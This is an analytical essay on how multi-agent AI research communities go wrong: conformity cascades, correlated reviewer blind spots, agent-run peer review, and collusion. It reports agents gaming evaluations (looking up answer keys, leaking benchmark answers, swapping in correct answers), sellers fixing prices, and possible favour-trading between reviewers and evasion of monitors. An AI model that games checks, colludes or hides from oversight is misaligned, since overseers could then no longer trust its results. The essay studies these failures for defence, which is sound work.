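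A group can also stay wrong after the original cause is gone. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), by De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, repeated the experiment with 100 pairs of political and social positions, on which models have preferences. On one pair, groups of 50 agents that started evenly divided always moved to the position the model preferred. When only 10% of the agents started with that position, nearly all the groups moved to the opposite one and stayed there. In another test, the researchers added 35 agents that never changed their minds, then later removed them. The other 50 agents kept the position they had been pushed into, although they had no memory.

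The effect depends on the question. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting influence. The paper also warns that "small numbers" of such agents can tip a group, but 35 added to 50 is hardly a small number. Opinions are also easier to shift than measurements that someone can repeat. Still, the result suggests that deleting a false claim from the record may not be enough, because the choices agents based on it remain visible and other agents may follow them.

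Small trials may be a poor guide to how a mistaken assumption spreads through a larger group. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) found in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* that interaction can magnify individual models' biases, create new ones or reverse a preference, and that these effects don't change in proportion to group size.

### Does sharing less make a community more reliable?

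Posting evidence along with verdicts prevents the cascades described above, but a community that shares all its data can still reach a wrong conclusion. *The communication structure of epistemic communities* (Zollman, 2007) simulates scientists choosing between two actions. In the usual illustration, doctors have an old drug that works 50% of the time and a new one that works either 50.1% or 49.9% of the time. Each doctor gives 1,000 patients the drug that currently looks better, sees the results of connected colleagues, updates by the rules of probability, and repeats.

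In the simulations, the new drug is better. But everyone already knows how well the old drug works, so only doctors who use the new one produce useful data. If a run of unlucky results leads all of them to give it up, no more data arrive and the mistake is permanent. This is more likely when every doctor sees everyone's results, because the same unlucky results reach the whole community at once. If the doctors are arranged in a ring and each sees only two neighbours' results, some will not see the unlucky ones and will keep testing the new drug, and their data can later convince the others to use it again.

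Zollman found that fully connected communities learned faster but were more often wrong. However, his simulated communities had at most ten members, and the drugs they compared were almost equally good. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) tested the model with a wider range of community sizes and drug differences. With ten doctors and a new drug that works 51% of the time, the ring's advantage was less than two percentage points. At 52.5% and above, it disappeared. The ring also helped larger communities less. With 100 doctors and Zollman's original drugs, the fully connected community was right 99.12% of the time and took 20 rounds on average, while the ring was always right but took 1,977.

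Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that sharing less helps only when learning is hard, which means few researchers, small samples and small differences. A research program has many ideas, so 1,000 agents could be spread over 300 of them, with only three or four agents on each. If all 1,000 tested one idea, they would be far outside the range where sharing less helps. The tests can be hard too. A change that lowers the loss by 0.01, tested with two runs of each recipe, has an effect half the size of its standard error. For the 51% drug tested on 1,000 patients, the effect is about 0.6 standard errors.

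Agents may also give up on ideas more easily than the doctors in Zollman's model, who weigh every result correctly. Misread null results were common in the experiment with 936 agents, and a single one could end work on a good idea if every agent reads the same record.

Even so, Rosenstock and colleagues suggest better responses to a shortage of data than withholding it. Some researchers can keep testing the option that looks worse, or the community can demand more evidence before it abandons an option. In a related model by Kummerfeld and Zollman, full connection did better than a ring once the agents tried the less promising option often enough. For the change that lowers the loss by 0.01, about 32 runs of each recipe would make the effect twice its standard error. A program could set a minimum like this before it lets agents mark an idea as dead, though 32 runs would be too many for most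 ideas. A rule that needs less compute would have agents report results from fewer runs as inconclusive.

*Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) cites Barkoczi and Galesic's finding that the effect of a well-connected network on performance depended on how its members learned from one another. A network that suits one model may therefore not suit another.

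### Facts that only one agent holds

Sharing less has a serious drawback when agents know different things. Suppose four agents must choose between two training recipes whose advantages are all equally important. Recipe X has three advantages, and all four agents know them. Recipe Y has four, but each agent knows a different one. Every agent sees three advantages for X and one for Y, so without discussion they would vote unanimously for X. If they shared everything they knew, they would count four advantages for Y and three for X, and choose Y.

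Psychologists call this a hidden profile. Anthropic used cases like this in its four-agent test, with 400 episodes per model. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right, but groups on most models were right only 17 to 36% of the time. The groups voted between two options, so guessing at random would have been right half the time, and the facts that everyone knew must have misled most of the groups. Anthropic notes that human groups fail in the same way. They converge on what everyone already knows, while the other facts either never come up or get dropped once a consensus has formed.

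An agent that readily believes its colleagues would do better here, but it would also be easier to mislead. Anthropic tested this separately by having an agent make ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it could not observe. Its only information came from four scripted scouts whose reports partly overlapped, and one scout lied at a fixed rate. Nobody told the agent that a scout might be unreliable, but the false reports eventually contradicted the honest ones, so it could find out. As the lies became more frequent, the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 0.62, while Mythos 5 stayed near 0.85. Newer models generally came closer to the accuracy that perfect lie detection would have given.

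More sceptical agents would do better against the lying scout but worse on the hidden profile, where the deciding fact comes from one agent and nobody else can confirm it. Anthropic concludes that no single level of trust fixes both problems, and points to human institutions that make trust conditional. Courts, for example, discount testimony from people with an interest in the outcome but protect a lone witness.

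In one of the two experiments, other scouts contradicted the liar, but in the other, nobody contradicted the agent that held a unique fact. Agents might therefore discount a source whose reports have repeatedly clashed with others', and check an unsupported claim when it would change the decision. Both steps require some duplicated work, because agents can contradict each other only if they have looked at the same thing. Most false claims in a research program will presumably be honest mistakes, but overlapping measurements reveal those just as well as lies.

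### Lost and incomplete messages

Sometimes an agent sends a correct message but something goes wrong in transit. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Messages Go Wrong*, using more than 29,000 runs across 100 tasks, three models and three arrangements of agents. They lost, delayed, replaced or damaged a message between agents and compared the outcome with that of undisturbed runs of the same task.

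| Arrangement | How the worker's evidence reaches the decision | Success when a message went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Through a verifier to the agent that decides | 3.3% |
| Hierarchical | To a supervisor, which verifies and decides | 3.2% |
| Flat | Through the verifier, and also directly to the agent that decides | 53.0% |

The "flat" arrangement is the sequential chain with one extra path, so this result does not show that groups of equals are more robust than hierarchies. The extra path helped only when the fault affected the handover of evidence, where it raised success by about 66 percentage points for lost messages and 42 for corrupted ones. When the fault occurred earlier, before the two paths divided, the difference was less than one point. Five of the six kinds of fault in the main experiment affected the handover, so the overall figure of 53% partly reflects the choice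 of faults.

Huang and colleagues (2025) found the opposite ranking in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*. When they made some agents produce errors, performance fell by 5.5% in a hierarchy and by 10.5% and 23.7% in two other structures. Their hierarchy has one agent above two others that also talk to each other, which may let the two catch each other's mistakes. Whether correct information has a second route to the decision seems to matter more than what the structure is called.

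Zhou and colleagues' results on incomplete messages are the most relevant to lost caveats. When the evidence never arrived, the failure was always immediately visible. But when a message arrived in the right format without the required evidence, 76% of the resulting failures were not immediately visible. In one run, a verifier accepted a message that lacked three required pieces of evidence. The final answer was correct, but the researchers counted the run as a failure because of the missing evidence. That standard is strict for an online task but reasonable for research. The extra path hardly reduced silent failures, which occurred in 17.6% of sequential runs and 16.6% of flat ones.

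Since the researchers caused the faults themselves, these figures do not measure how often messages go wrong in practice. They do show that a repair requires evidence free of the original fault. When an agent checked the evidence and fetched it again, all 18 runs in one sequential test succeeded, compared with none before. When the same fault also affected the new delivery, no runs succeeded. Similarly, reanalysing the data from the OPERA experiment could not reveal the loose cable that made neutrinos apparently travel faster than light. In the baseline example, an agent that doubts the figure of 3.25 should measure the baseline again with a different script rather than ask a colleague who read the same summary.

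### What to share, and when

Agents that share information early can start a cascade or end work on a good idea too soon, but if they share too little, decisive facts stay with individual agents. A program can partly avoid this tradeoff by sharing different kinds of information at different times.

Agents should immediately post which tasks they have claimed. This prevents duplicated work and reveals little about what the answer will be. They should also report a broken tool at once, since every hour of delay produces more bad results.

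A group is right more often if its first agents reach their verdicts independently. Suppose that in the cascade model the first 11 agents test warm-up and write down their verdicts before any of them looks at the record, and the rest then decide one at a time as before. The group is then right 89% of the time instead of 71%, and 95% of the time if the first 21 agents do this. The 21 can work in parallel, so the delay is only as long as one test. Copies of one model would gain less, because their errors are correlated. At a correlation of 0.14, the figure in the earlier voting example, the formula for averages makes 21 agents equivalent to between five and six independent ones.

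The delay helps only if each agent has enough evidence to form its own view. In the hidden profile, the agents' independent first verdicts would all be wrong, and publishing them would make the group look unanimous for the wrong option. Agents should therefore share evidence before conclusions, and each should list what it knows that may not be in the record. An agent often can't tell that it is the only one with a particular fact, so it helps if another agent compares the lists and asks about anything that appears only once. If the material fits in one context, a single agent can then read it all and decide, as the near-perfect solo results in Anthropic's test suggest.

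How long agents should work apart on larger questions is less clear. OpenAI had its Navier–Stokes groups work separately before pooling their insights, and particle physicists sometimes use blind analysis, which hides the result until they have fixed the method. Longer separation protects unpopular ideas, but agents also spend more time repeating each other's dead ends. The experiments described here mostly varied what agents could see, not when they could see it, so they give little guidance on the best interval. The choice could depend on how much damage a wrong conclusion would do. A baseline that hundreds of experiments will use justifies a delay of several hours, while a minor setting that one agent will use probably doesn't justify any.

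Correcting a mistaken claim also means correcting the work that relied on it. If an agent finds that the baseline is 3.20 rather than 3.25, someone has to update the summary, then find every change that agents accepted because it scored between those two numbers and every experiment that builds on one of those changes. If each result links to the measurements it used, a program can list the affected work automatically and send it back for testing.

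## Errors that agent reviewers share with agent authors

Many programs have agents review each other's results, because catching a false claim before anyone builds on it takes less work than tracing its effects afterwards. Review doesn't work if the reviewer fails to notice the kind of error that the author tends to make.

A reviewer agent shares a blind spot with an author agent when it would miss the author's error even after reading the author's reasoning. Correlated errors, by contrast, arise among agents that answer a question separately. A reviewer may catch an error that it would have made itself, because it can see the author's reasoning. Errors that the reviewer overlooks on purpose are not part of the blind spot.

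### What each extra reviewer adds

Suppose each reviewer misses 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, three reviewers together miss $0.2^3$, or 0.8%. Now suppose that 10% of errors are invisible to all of them. Each reviewer still misses 20% overall, so it must miss one in nine of the visible errors. If $b$ is the invisible share and $q$ is the chance that a reviewer misses a visible error, $n$ reviewers together miss

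$$b + (1-b)\,q^n.$$

| Reviewers | Errors missed, if misses are independent | Errors missed, if 10% are invisible to all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 10.0% |

Testing one reviewer doesn't show whether other reviewers would miss the same errors, and comparing two reviewers' lists doesn't reveal a shared blind spot either. Suppose there are 100 errors, ten of which neither reviewer can detect, and each reviewer independently finds 80 of the other 90. About 71 errors will appear on both lists. The usual way to estimate the total from this overlap gives 80 × 80/71, or about 90, which leaves out the ten errors that neither reviewer can detect.

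Invisible errors probably make up a larger share of the errors in submitted papers than of all the errors agents make, because authors check their own work first. Suppose an author makes 100 errors, ten of them invisible, and its own check misses those ten and one in nine of the rest. It submits work with 20 errors, half of them invisible. A copy of the author that reviews this work misses about 11 of the 20, or 56%, although it would have missed only 20% of the original 100. Tests that plant errors in finished papers may therefore overstate how well reviewers catch the errors that authors leave in.

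*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) summarizes controlled trials in which human reviewers found only a quarter to a third of the errors or weaknesses that researchers had inserted. But if seven people each missed 70% of errors independently, together they would miss only about 8%. Reviewers who all shared a blind spot for 10% of errors would miss at least that 10%, however many of them there were.

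Human reviewers' misses are correlated too, but they seem to be less alike than those of language models. In *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, Mueller and colleagues (2026) had eight models from different families review 1,404 submissions to machine-learning conferences. Each model's scores agreed with a human reviewer's about as well as another human's did. But the panel of eight scored papers as well as 2.4 to 3.0 people would, and the models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as people's. Together, the eight reviews left out 33 to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised. The researchers tried six remedies, including more varied models and instructions not to conform, but none both restored independent judgment and improved the scores.

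That measure counts only weaknesses that people raised, some of which may be mistaken or trivial. It also leaves out problems that only the models found, as Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) points out. The same article describes a test in which nine models decided whether to accept each paper. All nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers after reading AI reviews and on 5.8% after reading human ones. Some difference is expected because the conferences used the human reviews to make their decisions.

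In an abstract on the website OpenTrain, pairs of AI reviewers also overlapped more than pairs of people did (21% compared with 3%). The AI reviewers were good individually, and the one on GPT-5.2 outscored each paper's top-rated human reviewer. AI reviewers alone raised 26% of the issues, so people miss things too, and a mixed panel may be better than either kind alone.

Models miss some issues by chance, and more attempts can catch these. *More Than Mimicking Reviewers* (Parsa and Rezaei, 2026) reports that, on ten papers, independent samples covered 44.9% of the issues in past reviews. Removing duplicates and asking for new concerns raised coverage to 78.7% but took 3.6 times as many requests. Selecting the important concerns from a large pool is harder. The best 32 of 256 candidates would have preserved all of the pool's coverage, which was 79.3% when weighted by seriousness, but selectors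 that saw only the paper kept 40 to 44%. A model may therefore produce the right objection and still fail to rank it as important.

### A journal run by agents

The experiment with 936 agents was also a large trial of agent review. Ahmad, Schmidgall and 41 co-authors released it in November 2026 as *A Society of AI Scientists*. According to Maier, it grew from one laboratory to five and then to 35. People supplied the hardware, budgets and topics, and were supposed to leave the coding and editing to the agents. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. The agents wrote 936 studies, mostly on language models small enough for others to rerun the experiments. They exchanged about 9,500 messages and kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to output files.

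The agents were good at keeping those numbers right. Twenty of the first laboratory's 62 agents publicly corrected claims in papers they had not yet published, making 32 corrections in total. Only 22.6% of all studies reported support for their main hypothesis, and negative results received as many citations as positive ones once both earned the same credit. When agents recomputed headline findings from the saved files, they reproduced every claim they tested.

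The agents were much worse at interpreting the numbers, as the misread null results show. They could still detect some overclaiming. Reviewers at the Journal of Agent Research, which one laboratory founded in the last week, flagged it in about three-quarters of submissions. Agents may notice a fault when asked to look for it but still commit it when they write.

The journal's 1,408 reviews cost $52.65 in total, and its referees read only the text of a paper. They caught a known flaw in 11 of 16 drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which disclosed the limitation. A referee that objected at random two-thirds of the time would have done about as well. According to the journal's agent editor, the referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one". Sixteen pairs is a small sample, but referees that object to disclosed limitations could lead authors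 to hide them.

When a credit outage stopped the referees, the editor read the code of three waiting submissions instead. Within 15 minutes it had found that the code in each one did not match the paper's claims. One program looked up the answer key, one prompt gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover, and one script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor's warning, another agent checked its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into it, and withdrew it. Without the leak, the submission's accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer significant.

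A guest editor then wrote scripts to test 276 of the referees' criticisms against the authors' own data. Of these, 77 of the 156 major criticisms and 24 of the 120 minor ones proved serious enough to reverse a paper's main conclusion. The referees' objections were therefore worth testing but unreliable as final judgments, and a program that ignored the minor ones would have missed almost a quarter of the overturned conclusions. This method can test only objections that somebody raised, so it cannot catch errors that the referees fail to notice.

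### What judges that are language models can establish

Ahmad and colleagues also had two Gemini models compare 202 agent studies with matched human preprints, with author information removed. On ten-point scales, the agent studies scored 2.08 points higher on how well claims matched the evidence, 2.01 higher on experimental rigour and 1.27 higher on reproducibility detail. The human preprints scored 0.39 higher on novelty and 0.30 higher on significance. The agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured process for replication. Studies from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human preprints.

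These ratings are reasonable evidence about features visible in the text, such as how fully a paper describes its methods, but they cannot establish that the experiments were sound. Elsewhere in the study, all 21 text-only judge configurations failed a simple check against text with its words scrambled. The agents' largest advantage was in matching claims to evidence, which is odd because most of their abstracts with null results treated those results as proof of no effect. Either the human preprints overclaimed even more, or the judges missed the same error that the agents made, and the ratings can't show which.

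The novelty comparison within one field depends less on an overall score. The agents' largest research topic was continual learning, in which a model learns new material without losing what it already knows. Of 166 human papers on it, 90% introduced something new, such as a method or benchmark, compared with 20% of 125 agent studies. A fix that beat the strongest baseline appeared in 76% of the human papers and 11% of the agent studies. But the human papers had all been accepted by major conferences, which select for novelty. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) summarizes the whole study as finding more rigorous research with far fewer novel concepts, and both findings need these qualifications.

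The agents also built little on one another's work. Their citation chains were no deeper than chance would produce.

The evidence in favour of AI review is similarly disputed. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found that AI reviews were better than reviews by well-paid experts on every measure they could construct. Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, objects that ChatGPT judged the reviews and that language models reason in similar ways. Former editors also compared reviews, but Li doubts that they had read the papers closely enough to judge scientific depth. Even if King and Worthington are right about individual reviews, several excellent reviews can all miss the same error.

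### Reading the text

A reviewer that reads only a paper sees only what the author chose to write. It can notice contradictions, unsupported conclusions and an unsuitable method, but it often can't tell a wrong number from a right one. If a paper gives the baseline loss as 3.25, nothing in the text shows that the true value is 3.20.

Missing material is even harder to notice, because no sentence in the paper is wrong. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found that language models checking clinical notes had this trouble with omissions, and extra votes and new prompts did not make their detection reliable enough to use. In a separate study it cites, physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages caught omissions about as often as other errors, roughly a quarter to a third of the time. The tasks were different, so the comparison between physicians and models is only suggestive. In a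 research paper, the omission might be a control experiment that neither author nor reviewer thought of.

Soundness also seems to be the hardest quality to judge from a written idea. In *InsightPro* (2026), GPT-6 Astra's ratings of 72 research ideas agreed with experts' ratings as well as the experts agreed with one another on every dimension except soundness, which was also the dimension the experts agreed on least.

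Language models that judge whether a reviewer caught an error can share the reviewer's blind spots. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors in real papers and had a panel of language models decide whether each review had caught them. For one astrophysics paper, a human annotator judged the same 132 cases without seeing the panel's decisions and agreed with the panel on 127. In the other five, the panel credited a detection that the annotator rejected, so the reviews' detection rate was 34.8% according to the panel and 31.1% according to the annotator. The panel's error was small here, but a single paper is little evidence about others.

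A reviewer's miss rate also means little without its false alarm rate. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites a test in which twelve current models reviewed matching correct and faulty modules in Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Eleven of them missed at most 3.5% of the faulty modules but rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. Adding reviewers can raise the false alarm rate. If three reviewers each independently reject 20% of sound papers, and one objection is enough for rejection, together they reject 49%.

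### Running the code

Running an experiment's code gives the reviewer evidence that the author did not write. It can expose a misreported number, leaked answers or a script that doesn't do what the paper claims, but it does not correct a bad design. If an agent tests longer warm-up with only two runs per recipe and concludes that it has no effect, an exact rerun will return the same scores, and the conclusion will still be faulty. Agents could therefore reproduce every number they tested in a collection full of misread null results.

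Reviewers also have to decide what to run. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 changes that agents had written for Django. The researchers labelled 55 of the changes as wrong, although all but a few of these passed a benchmark's ordinary tests and failed only stricter ones. The reviewers could run the code and write their own tests, but they accepted 65 to 78% of the wrong changes at low effort and 45 to 51% at high effort.

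A reviewer that misunderstands a requirement in the same way as the author can write a test that the wrong code passes. Shen and colleagues also found that Opus 5.5 was more likely to accept a wrong change when it could recall the official fix, perhaps because the change looked familiar. Some of the reviewer's apparent misses may not be errors, because for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original request may not have required the behaviour that the strict test checks. Two of the researchers work for Trust My Bot, which makes a tool that relies on this kind of review.

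Some useful checks require no experiments. The organizers of Agents4Science, a 2025 conference with AI systems as lead authors and reviewers, used a program to search the web for every cited reference. Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025) report in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* that only about 44% of 253 submissions had no references flagged as possibly invented. Such a search can catch an invented reference even when its title is plausible enough that it might fool a reader.

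### Checking a proof by machine

Lean doesn't accept a step just because it is plausible, as agents tend to. If a proof passes and uses no unproved assumptions, the stated theorem follows from its definitions, barring a fault in Lean itself. But Lean doesn't check whether the stated theorem is the one the author meant to prove. For example, it would accept a proof that every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square. This is true only because there are no such primes, so the proof establishes nothing about squares.

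Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a research swarm in which Lean accepted 34 of 71 tasks because of a shortcut in a definition. In another study, an audit rejected 19 of 44 proofs because they used a placeholder that makes Lean assume a result. Lean can list every assumption behind a proof, so a program can detect the placeholder, but an altered definition doesn't appear in that list. Torres (2026) reports in *No. 036* a gap between the stated theorem and its Lean version in an OpenAI preprint on matrix multiplication.

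Somebody therefore has to compare the formal statement with the intended one, and this comparison has the same weaknesses as any other review done by reading. But the statement is usually much shorter than the proof, so a careful comparison is feasible. A second agent on a different model could formalize the claim without seeing the first version, and the program could then ask for a Lean proof that the two are equivalent. This would catch a misreading unless both agents shared it.

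Programs that check other kinds of results can also have faults. In Gusev and Bernal Neira's project, agents built a checker for numerical bounds in optimization and reported certified bounds for 269 of 289 benchmark problems. Agents later audited the checker and found that it had accepted invalid steps. After repairs, 188 of the old bounds passed, and a new run certified 203. None of the original bounds turned out to be false, but some of their certificates had not justified them.

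### Whether models favour their own family

A reviewer might also overrate papers because a model from its own family wrote them. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite earlier work in which models favoured their own outputs, but evidence from real peer review is less direct. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) analysed more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from three machine-learning conferences. At first, reviews written with a language model's help seemed especially favourable to papers written with such help.

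Sharma and colleagues then looked at reviews written entirely by models and found that their ratings were too compressed to separate good papers from bad. Compression can look like favouritism towards papers written with language models. Suppose strong papers deserve 8 and weak ones 4, but a model gives them 7 and 6. Weak papers gain two points and strong papers lose one. If weak papers were more often written with language models, the reviewer would appear to favour model-assisted papers even if its ratings didn't depend on who wrote them.

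At Agents4Science, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 scored every complete submission from 1 to 6. GPT-5 gave the lowest average score, 2.30, although GPT models had helped write 62.5% of the accepted papers. Claude averaged 3.0 and Gemini 4.23. In one review, Gemini called a paper "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected that it reported only positive results. Human experts also scored the 79 papers with the highest model scores. Gemini's scores differed from theirs by 2.73 points on average, compared with 0.91 for GPT-5 and 1.09 for Claude. Because these papers had the highest model scores, they probably include many that Gemini had overrated.

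GPT-5's harshness is evidence against a large bonus for its own family, but it could still be slightly less harsh with that family's papers. A better test would have every model review papers from every family, including its own. Suppose model A gives its own family's papers 7 on average and model B's papers 6, while B gives both groups 5. Comparing A's one-point gap with B's zero gap cancels out paper quality and the reviewers' general harshness, leaving a one-point difference that depends on which model reviewed which family's papers.

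A reviewer agent may give higher scores to papers from its own model family because it shares the author's blind spots and finds fewer faults, rather than because it favours that family. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by planting the same known errors in papers from the reviewer's family and from another. If the reviewer finds the errors equally often in both but still scores its own family higher, a shared blind spot is a less likely explanation.

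Both problems are reasons to use reviewers from a different model family than the author's. Torres describes MoltJournal, an agent preprint server that draws its review panels from several families where possible. But changing families has limited effect, since the eight families in Mueller and colleagues' study still left out a third or more of the weaknesses that people raised. Using a separate reviewer agent also has limits. In a protein design competition that Torres describes, one team found that such an agent helped but did not guarantee correct work, because the agents shared assumptions.

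### When people cannot review everything

Gusev and Bernal Neira, of Purdue University, ran into the limits of human review when they used swarms of ordinary coding agents for research. They gave the swarms a topic or a whole field, some papers and tools, and an instruction to keep making progress, but no scientific ideas. The agents ran on OpenAI and Anthropic models through subscriptions that cost $800 a month. At ordinary prices, the first four weeks of usage would have cost more than $15,000.

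Within weeks, the agents had produced material for 45 papers, 22 of them complete drafts, and proposals for eight experimental programs. On the first day of one run, they wrote more notes than the researchers could read in a week. If each of the 53 items takes three working days to check, one person would need about 160 working days, or more than seven months, to check them all. Three days is short for a careful check of a long mathematical paper, so the real figure is probably higher.

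An agent with no memory of the work had to review each result, and agents running one company's model checked work done with the other company's model. Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major scientific error in the part they checked, but they had not checked everything, nor had they checked whether the Lean statements matched the drafts. Agents had found every error that the researchers knew of. This shows that agent review was useful, but not that it was sufficient, because the errors that agents found can't include any that they all missed.

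Requiring a person to approve every result would not solve the problem. Gusev and Bernal Neira expect people to approve more than they can read, since a signature looks the same whether or not the signer read the result. They recommend that experts check a random sample of the claims that agents have accepted, publish the error rate, and repeat the audit whenever the models change. A field could then accept agent review for a given kind of result as long as audits show that agents judge it no worse than people do.

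The work required for sampling depends mainly on the precision wanted, not on how much the agents produce. If experts check 300 random claims and find no errors, the error rate is probably below 1%, because at that rate they would have had only a 5% chance of finding none. This is true whether the swarm has made 10,000 claims or a million. However, it assumes that the experts notice every error in the claims they check. If they notice only 30% of errors, as in the trials of human reviewers, a clean sample shows only that the error rate is probably below about 3.3%.

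Small audits are less informative. Checking 20 of the 53 Purdue items would take about 12 weeks, and if five of the 53 were seriously flawed, a random sample of 20 would miss all five about 8% of the time. Audits take less time if agents present their work as separate claims, each with a list of the checks it has passed and what remains unchecked, as Gusev and Bernal Neira suggest. An expert can then examine one formal statement or one calculation without reviewing a whole paper.

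Humans can estimate how many accepted claims are false by checking a random sample, but most of the false claims will remain in place. They should therefore also spend some of their time checking the claims that would do the most damage if wrong, such as those about a widely used baseline.

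## Collusion and conflict between agents

Random audits can reveal errors that reviewers missed, but a reviewer may also notice an error and let it through as a favour to the author. Agents collude when each agent's actions depend on what the others do, or on what it expects them to do, and the joint result conflicts with the purpose they were given.

Neither condition is enough by itself. Two agents that split a proof between them depend on each other, but they serve the program's purpose. Two copies that misread the same null result harm the program, but each would have made the mistake without the other.

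Agents can collude while following their own instructions, because collusion defeats the purpose of the whole arrangement, which can differ from those instructions. A seller told only to maximise its profit follows that instruction when it fixes prices with its rivals, but it defeats the market's purpose of making sellers compete. Similarly, an author agent told to get its papers accepted could trade favourable reviews, which would defeat the purpose of review.

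### How to tell whether agents are colluding

Agents can agree explicitly, by sending messages such as "I'll accept your paper if you accept mine". They can also adjust to each other tacitly, by reacting to public information. For example, a reviewer might see in the record that lenient reviewers later receive lenient reviews, and start approving weak papers without messaging anyone. Copies can also act alike just because they are similar, as when 18 agents gave a branch the same name. That isn't collusion, because no agent's choice depended on another's.

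One way to test how agents are cooperating is to block messages between them. If they stop cooperating, they were relying on an explicit agreement. If they stop only when the public information is hidden as well, they were adjusting to that information. If they continue even then, they are probably acting alike just because they are similar.

Another test is to replace one of the agents with a script that never returns a favour. Once the other agent learns of the replacement, it should change its behaviour if it was colluding, but not if the two agents were merely similar. This test also catches a case that cutting the communication channel would miss, where a copy does a favour because it expects the other copy to reason the same way.

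Suppose an author and a reviewer run on the same model, and the author will later review the reviewer's own paper. The reviewer approves 60% of the author's papers that contain a known flaw. To test for collusion, the program sends the reviewer the same papers under the name of an agent that will never review its work. The reviewer will still miss any flaw it couldn't see before. If the approval rate stays at 60%, the reviewer has a blind spot or low standards. If it falls to 20%, the reviewer's decisions depend on whose name is on the paper.

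The program can then restore the author's name and block private messages. If approval falls to 20% again, the agents were making deals by message. If it stays at 60%, the reviewer is probably relying on the public record of who reviews whom. The substitute name needs a similar track record, because a reviewer might also trust an author that has been reliable. Replacing the author with an agent on a different model would be a worse test, since its papers would contain different flaws.

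### Fixing prices

Anthropic had between three and eight agents sell the same product, with the same wholesale price and instructions to maximise their own profit. Buyers choose the cheapest seller in such a game, so competing sellers undercut one another until the price is close to the wholesale cost. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. One argued in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. Without any direct channel, they still matched prices through the public listings board.

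Anthropic counts the second result as collusion too, but matching prices do not establish collusion. Competing sellers with the same costs also end up at the same price, and copies might choose the same price independently. Evidence that prices stayed well above the wholesale cost would strengthen the case, as would a run in which the sellers could not see the board.

Collusion is possible in such games because the sellers meet repeatedly. Suppose $n$ sellers keep the price high and share a profit of 100 per round. A seller that undercuts the rest takes the whole 100 once, after which a price war leaves everyone with nothing. If the chance of another round is always $\delta$, a seller that keeps to the agreement can expect to earn

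$$\frac{100/n}{1-\delta}$$

in total. Undercutting pays if this is less than 100, which is the case when $\delta$ is below $1 - 1/n$. The threshold is 67% for three sellers and 87.5% for eight. Collusion is therefore harder to sustain in larger groups, and self-interested sellers that meet only once have no reason to keep their word.

The game gives every seller a reason to collude. Many research agents have nothing to gain from a favour, so the experiment is weak evidence about how often such agents would trade favours. It is more relevant to programs where agents compete for compute or reputation, as they do in Asaria and colleagues' population. If accepted papers bring in grants and the same agents keep reviewing one another, their incentives resemble the sellers'. A program could weaken these incentives by drawing reviewers from a large pool, so that the same two agents rarely meet again.

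### Written rules and enforced rules

The simplest way to discourage collusion is to forbid it in the agents' instructions. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared this with enforcement, using a market with two firms and two products. The firms could not exchange messages. In each round they chose how much of each product to make, and prices fell as total output rose. The researchers looked for signs that the firms were dividing the market, with each taking over a different product.

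| Rules | Runs with severe collusion | Average level of collusion (0 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45 of 90 | 3.10 |
| Written ban in the instructions | 40 of 90 | 3.02 |
| Monitoring and fines | 5 of 90 | 1.82 |

The written ban did not reliably reduce collusion. The average level of collusion fell from 3.20 to 2.40 when both firms ran on Grok-4 Fast but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 when both ran on GPT-5 Mini.

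Under the enforced rules, an ordinary program watched the quantities that the firms produced. It first issued a warning, then fines that rose from 35% to 100% of a round's profit, and in a few cases a suspension. The threat alone was seldom enough, since 81 of the 90 runs involved at least one penalty or warning. The researchers give a simple condition for deterrence:

$$pS \ge \Delta\pi,$$

where $p$ is the chance that collusion triggers a penalty, $S$ is the size of the penalty and $\Delta\pi$ is the gain from colluding. If collusion brings in an extra 100 and the chance of a penalty is one in four, the penalty has to be at least 400.

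The drop from 50% to 5.6% is impressive, but the program fined firms for much the same patterns that the researchers used to measure collusion, so some firms may have learned only to stay below the program's limits.

The measure also records how the firms divide the market, not what buyers pay. The experiment copies an earlier one by Lin and colleagues, in which each firm could make one product for 40 a unit and the other for 50. Under its demand conditions, competing firms would each make about 47 units of their cheaper product and 27 of the other, and the price would be about 63. Lin's agents often settled at around 80 and 5. This counts as severe collusion on the scale above, but it lowers the price to 57.50, so it is doubtful that this division defeats the purpose of the market.

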